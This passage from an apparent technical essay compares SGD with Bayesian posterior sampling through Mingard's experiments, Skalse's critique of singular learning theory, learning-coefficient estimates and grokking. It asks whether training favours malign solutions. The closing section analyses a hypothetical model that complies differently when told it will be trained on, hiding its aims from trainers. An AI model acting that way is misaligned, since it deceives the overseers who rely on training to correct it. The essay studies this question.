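Langevin dynamics, a process from physics, does sample a posterior. A point moves downhill on the loss while random kicks of equal strength push it in every direction. After long enough, the time it has spent in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. SGD also moves downhill with random kicks, because each batch gives a slightly different slope. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would be a Langevin process if these kicks were equally strong everywhere and in every direction. It would then sample the posterior if their overall strength was also right. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which ends up bouncing around an optimum, and finds settings that make the bouncing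 approximate the posterior there. But this result covers only the area around one optimum, and SGD could take far longer than any training run to reach a very different solution.

Batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. In the network with output ax + us(x), u affects the output only on an input that never appears in training, so its gradient is zero on every batch and SGD never changes it. If u starts from its prior distribution, the chance of a dangerous error stays at 32%, as it did under the posterior. SGD matches the posterior here only because the initial weights came from the prior.

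Weight decay breaks this agreement. Suppose it shrinks every weight by 0.01% per step. After 100,000 steps, u is about 0.005% of its starting value, so it would have had to start above 22,000 to cause a dangerous error. A Bayesian learner with a normal prior, the usual counterpart of weight decay, still has a 32% chance of making that error. Weight decay would not remove a mechanism that shares its weights with something useful for prediction, because fitting the data would keep those weights from decaying away.

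### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They repeated this a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on all 100 test images. For the Bayesian side, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, an approximation to the network's posterior that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide.

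Of the about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to label 100 images as odd or even, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The 913 labellings that both methods found held 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. For the most probable labellings, the two methods' frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and with recurrent networks on film reviews. They conclude that most of the bias towards good solutions is present before training begins and that SGD adds a smaller correction.

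This is good evidence about ordinary test performance, but it hardly bears on malign solutions. A million runs are unlikely to turn up a solution that SGD finds once in a billion. More importantly, the test images came from the same collection as the training images. The experiment counts a network that labels all 100 test images correctly but errs on some special input as the same function as a network without that fault, so it can't show how either method divides its probability between the two.

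### Where the agreement fails

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, returns to the question with harder cases. For small networks on easy data, he finds that the logarithm of a function's probability under the optimiser is roughly *a* times the logarithm of its Bayesian probability, where *a* is usually 1 or slightly more. If *a* is 1.2, Bayesian odds of 1,000 to 1 become about 4,000 to 1. If the relation were exact, training could change the odds between two functions but not which one is more probable.

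The agreement between the trained network and the Gaussian process is much weaker for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their overall performance differed by only 1.4 percentage points, but they got different images right. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained network. Mingard infers that the optimiser had learned features that the prior doesn't capture.

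A network's features are the numbers it passes to its final layer. In the wide networks where SGD and the posterior agree, the earlier layers stay close to their random starting weights, and training mostly finds a good combination of random features. This doesn't work in narrower networks. In one of Mingard's tests on handwritten digits, a network with frozen random features needed a final layer about 1,000 units wide to fit the training data, and it reached 95% accuracy on test images. When training could change the features, 20 units were enough. A working planner is unlikely to be among a network's random features, so the learned-goal version concerns networks in which training builds new ones. The close agreement in wide networks therefore offers little support for using posterior odds in the learned-goal version.

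In another experiment, trained networks behaved more like a majority vote over the posterior than a random draw from it. Mingard gave a five-layer network very large initial weights, which makes its posterior extremely noisy. A random draw from the Gaussian process had a test error of 41%, but a majority vote over many draws had an error of about 10%. Networks trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, had an average error of 9.8%. This difference could matter for rare errors. If malign solutions held 30% of a posterior and all erred on the same input, a random draw would err there 30% of the time, but a network that followed the majority would answer correctly. If they held 70%, that network would always err on that input.

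Parity functions show that a posterior can also favour a rule that small steps are unlikely to reach. Suppose an input has 50 bits, the answer is 1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1, and the learner has to find out which bits count. There are 2^50 possible rules. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong rules that remain, so a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on every rule needs only slightly more than 50 examples. But any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a rule that is wrong about a single bit does no better than chance, and gradient descent gets almost no guidance from being nearly right. Hubinger and colleagues had the same worry about search algorithms, which may be useless when half built. A malign planner could have much of the posterior probability and still be very hard for gradient descent to reach.

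### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who worked on the million-network experiment, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) that the theory can't explain why networks tend to learn functions that generalise. He says that which functions a Bayesian network favours depends on its prior over weights and on its parameter-function map, which determines the function each setting of the weights computes. Singular learning theory, he argues, is so general that it ignores both. The summary of the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* claims that the theory does explain why networks generalise.

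Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The higher powers have more parameters, so there are more ways to vary the weights without changing their coefficients. He concludes that the learning coefficient favours complicated polynomials over simple ones. Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which solution had the lower learning coefficient. A short calculation suggests that the example fails. If the inputs are spread over an interval, the loss behaves like a sum of squared errors in the five polynomial coefficients. Each polynomial coefficient contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ, whether its true value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both x² and x⁴. The multiplicity is 9 for x² and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the simpler function.

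Skalse's general claim does not depend on this example, since the lookup table of Lau and colleagues is a case where λ favours the more complex function. Murfet accepted the claim too. He separated the question of how a model with excess parameters can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering, from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, which it is far from answering. He still thinks it narrows the second question. With n examples, the expected loss of a random draw from the posterior is about

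L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν is a second quantity, the singular fluctuation. What remains is to explain why L₀, λ and ν are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction but expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly. Patrick Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré*, answered that such a study could itself count as part of singular learning theory.

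Others replied that spare hidden units create flat directions at simple solutions. For example, when a network with four hidden units learns data generated by a three-unit network, the spare unit can duplicate another unit, and the two can split that unit's output in any proportion. Skalse thinks a low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks, and objects only to treating this as a consequence of the theory.

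Skalse and Murfet also differ over how much data the theory needs. Skalse finds the infinite-data limit uninteresting because older learning theory already explains generalisation there. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that at finite sample sizes the error in Watanabe's approximation could be exponentially large in the number of parameters. Murfet treats this as an empirical question. The free energy formula has worked better than he expected in small models with little data, but he says nobody knows whether it remains useful for language models.

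### A ceiling on probability without a floor

Skalse's explanation is that a function of complexity K fills roughly a fraction 2^(−K) of parameter space, and that SGD roughly samples from the parameter settings that fit the data. If both statements were exact, Christiano's comparison of program lengths would apply to trained networks with little change. Most of the evidence for the first statement supports only an upper limit on the fraction of parameter space a function fills.

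Mingard measured how often networks with random weights compute each Boolean function (a rule that turns several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output). The probability of a function stays below about 2^(−aK), where K is an estimate of its complexity. The coefficient a is 1 when the initial weights are small. It is lower when they are large, so those networks have a weaker preference for simplicity and generalise badly. An extra 200 bits of complexity lowers the upper bound by a factor of 2^200 when a = 1, and by a factor of 2^100 when a = 0.5.

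A commenter on Skalse's post explained why such a ceiling is unsurprising. One can specify a function by describing the architecture and then repeatedly halving the parameter space until only settings that compute the function remain. If those settings fill a fraction 2^(−50) of the space, this takes about 50 bits plus the description of the architecture, so the function's complexity can't be much higher than that total. The same reasoning applies to polynomial fits, which often generalise poorly. The ceiling still allows a function with a short program to have almost no volume, whereas the malign hypothesis requires a guaranteed minimum volume, as in the second of Bushnaq's conjectures.

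Mingard also studied a simplified network with discrete weights and proved that its settings correspond to formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of conditions joined by "or", each made of inputs joined by "and". Random weights produce functions with short formulas exponentially more often than functions with long ones. A program for the parity of ten bits fits on one line, but the shortest such formula has 512 conditions with ten inputs each. Weight decay greatly improved generalisation on parity functions in this model by pushing the weights towards small values that the prior alone rarely produces.

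Mingard found that the prior follows Zipf's law across many architectures, meaning that the r-th most probable function has a probability proportional to 1/r. He says the universal prior has the same shape in the limit. But two priors with this shape can rank functions in completely different orders, and Christiano's argument depends on where the malign functions rank.

Like Bushnaq, Skalse thinks circuit size matters. He expects fully connected networks to favour functions that small Boolean circuits can compute. A simulated civilisation would rank extremely low by that measure, even if its program were short. Skalse also thinks it fairly likely that the choice of architecture could strongly affect the chance that a model learns goal-directed behaviour.

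### Measuring the learning coefficient

The random walk that Lau and colleagues use to estimate λ near trained weights is a version of Langevin dynamics. It estimates the slope of the loss from small batches, so each step takes about as much computation as a step of SGD. It also reduces the influence of the data by a factor of log n, so that the weights move far enough to measure how quickly the loss rises. If a network trained on 50,000 images has an average loss of 0.021 nats during the walk and 0.001 at its starting point, the estimate of λ is 0.02 × 50,000/log 50,000, or about 92.

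They applied this to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries part of each step into the next) all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Most of the runs reached almost zero training loss, so the estimates differed between networks whose training loss was nearly the same. Which of these networks training finds therefore depends on settings that don't appear in the posterior, and a developer who changes the batch size may get a different solution from the same data, architecture and prior.

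Researchers have used the same geometry to follow language models as they learn. In-context learning emerges in stages during a transformer's training, and researchers can tell when each stage begins and ends from changes in the loss landscape around the current weights. In Daniel Filan's interview *38.2* (2024), Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory, discusses a refined coefficient that measures part of a network or uses a particular kind of data. It led researchers to discover a new circuit in language models, where a circuit is a group of components that work together.

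None of these measurements compares a malign solution with an intended one. The nearest substitute would be to compare λ between a backdoored network and a clean one with equal training loss, but nobody seems to have published that either.

### From memorising to calculating

The closest available comparison is grokking, in which a network learns the rule behind its training data only after fitting that data perfectly. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, where results wrap round to 0 after 96. By step 1,000 it had memorised the training examples, but its accuracy on other examples was still near chance. By step 100,000 it had learned the general rule.

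To estimate the complexity of the weights, they rounded each weight to one of four levels, cut the weight matrices into 4-by-4 blocks, and scored each block by how often small Turing machines produce it. The total estimated complexity stayed high while the network memorised, fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest once the network had generalised. At that point they could skip the attention heads in the middle third of the layers with almost no effect on accuracy. To study the learning coefficient, λ, they designed a separate, simpler learner for which it could be calculated.

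One operation has 9,409 pairs of numbers. A table of all the answers takes about 62,000 bits, while a program for the rule might take a few hundred. The network still reached a memorising solution first, so a solution can be much shorter than the alternative without being the one a network has learned at a given moment. A developer who had stopped at step 1,000 would have had a network that was perfect on its training data but useless on other inputs. But the later drop in complexity supports the view that continued training can favour simpler solutions even when the training answers are already right.

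People disagree about whether such cases count against the Bayesian picture. One commenter on Skalse's post said that explaining why networks sometimes memorise modular addition requires distinguishing SGD from posterior sampling. Skalse answered that memorising solutions have some posterior probability, so sampling would sometimes find them too, and asked whether SGD finds them more often than the theory predicts. Comparing those frequencies seems the right test, although the result will also depend on how long training runs.

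Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, applied the same kind of complexity score to small networks whose weights take only two values. They trained 200 networks of each of five sizes on handwritten digits. Entropy, which measures only how varied the blocks are, followed the training loss less closely than the complexity score did. This is weaker evidence than the grokking result, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. Both scores also describe patterns in the weights, and a network with simple patterns in its weights could still compute a harmful function.

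### Behaviour that depends on being trained

Zhang and colleagues could test their transformer on every possible input. Nobody can do that with a language model, so evidence about whether it has a goal must come partly from its behavior in chosen situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies with 20% of certain requests when its input says that developers will train on the conversation, and with 5% when its input says they won't. This difference would be relevant to the learned-goal version, because it would show that the model represents information about its own training and acts on it, but it would not be evidence for a simulated world inside the network.

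The training text and rewards could produce the same difference without a lasting goal. Human writing includes many discussions and stories about AI systems that hide their aims from their trainers, and a model that has learned to continue such text may do so when its input describes a similar scene. Rewards could also have taught it to answer differently when a request resembles a test. If either explanation is right, the gap between 20% and 5% should change substantially with the wording of the scenario and the documents in the training data. A stable goal should lead the model to favour the same outcome across many descriptions of the situation, including ones unlike anything in its training data.

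Both explanations can be true at once. If a model picked up a goal from stories and then pursued it consistently, it would still have a learned goal.
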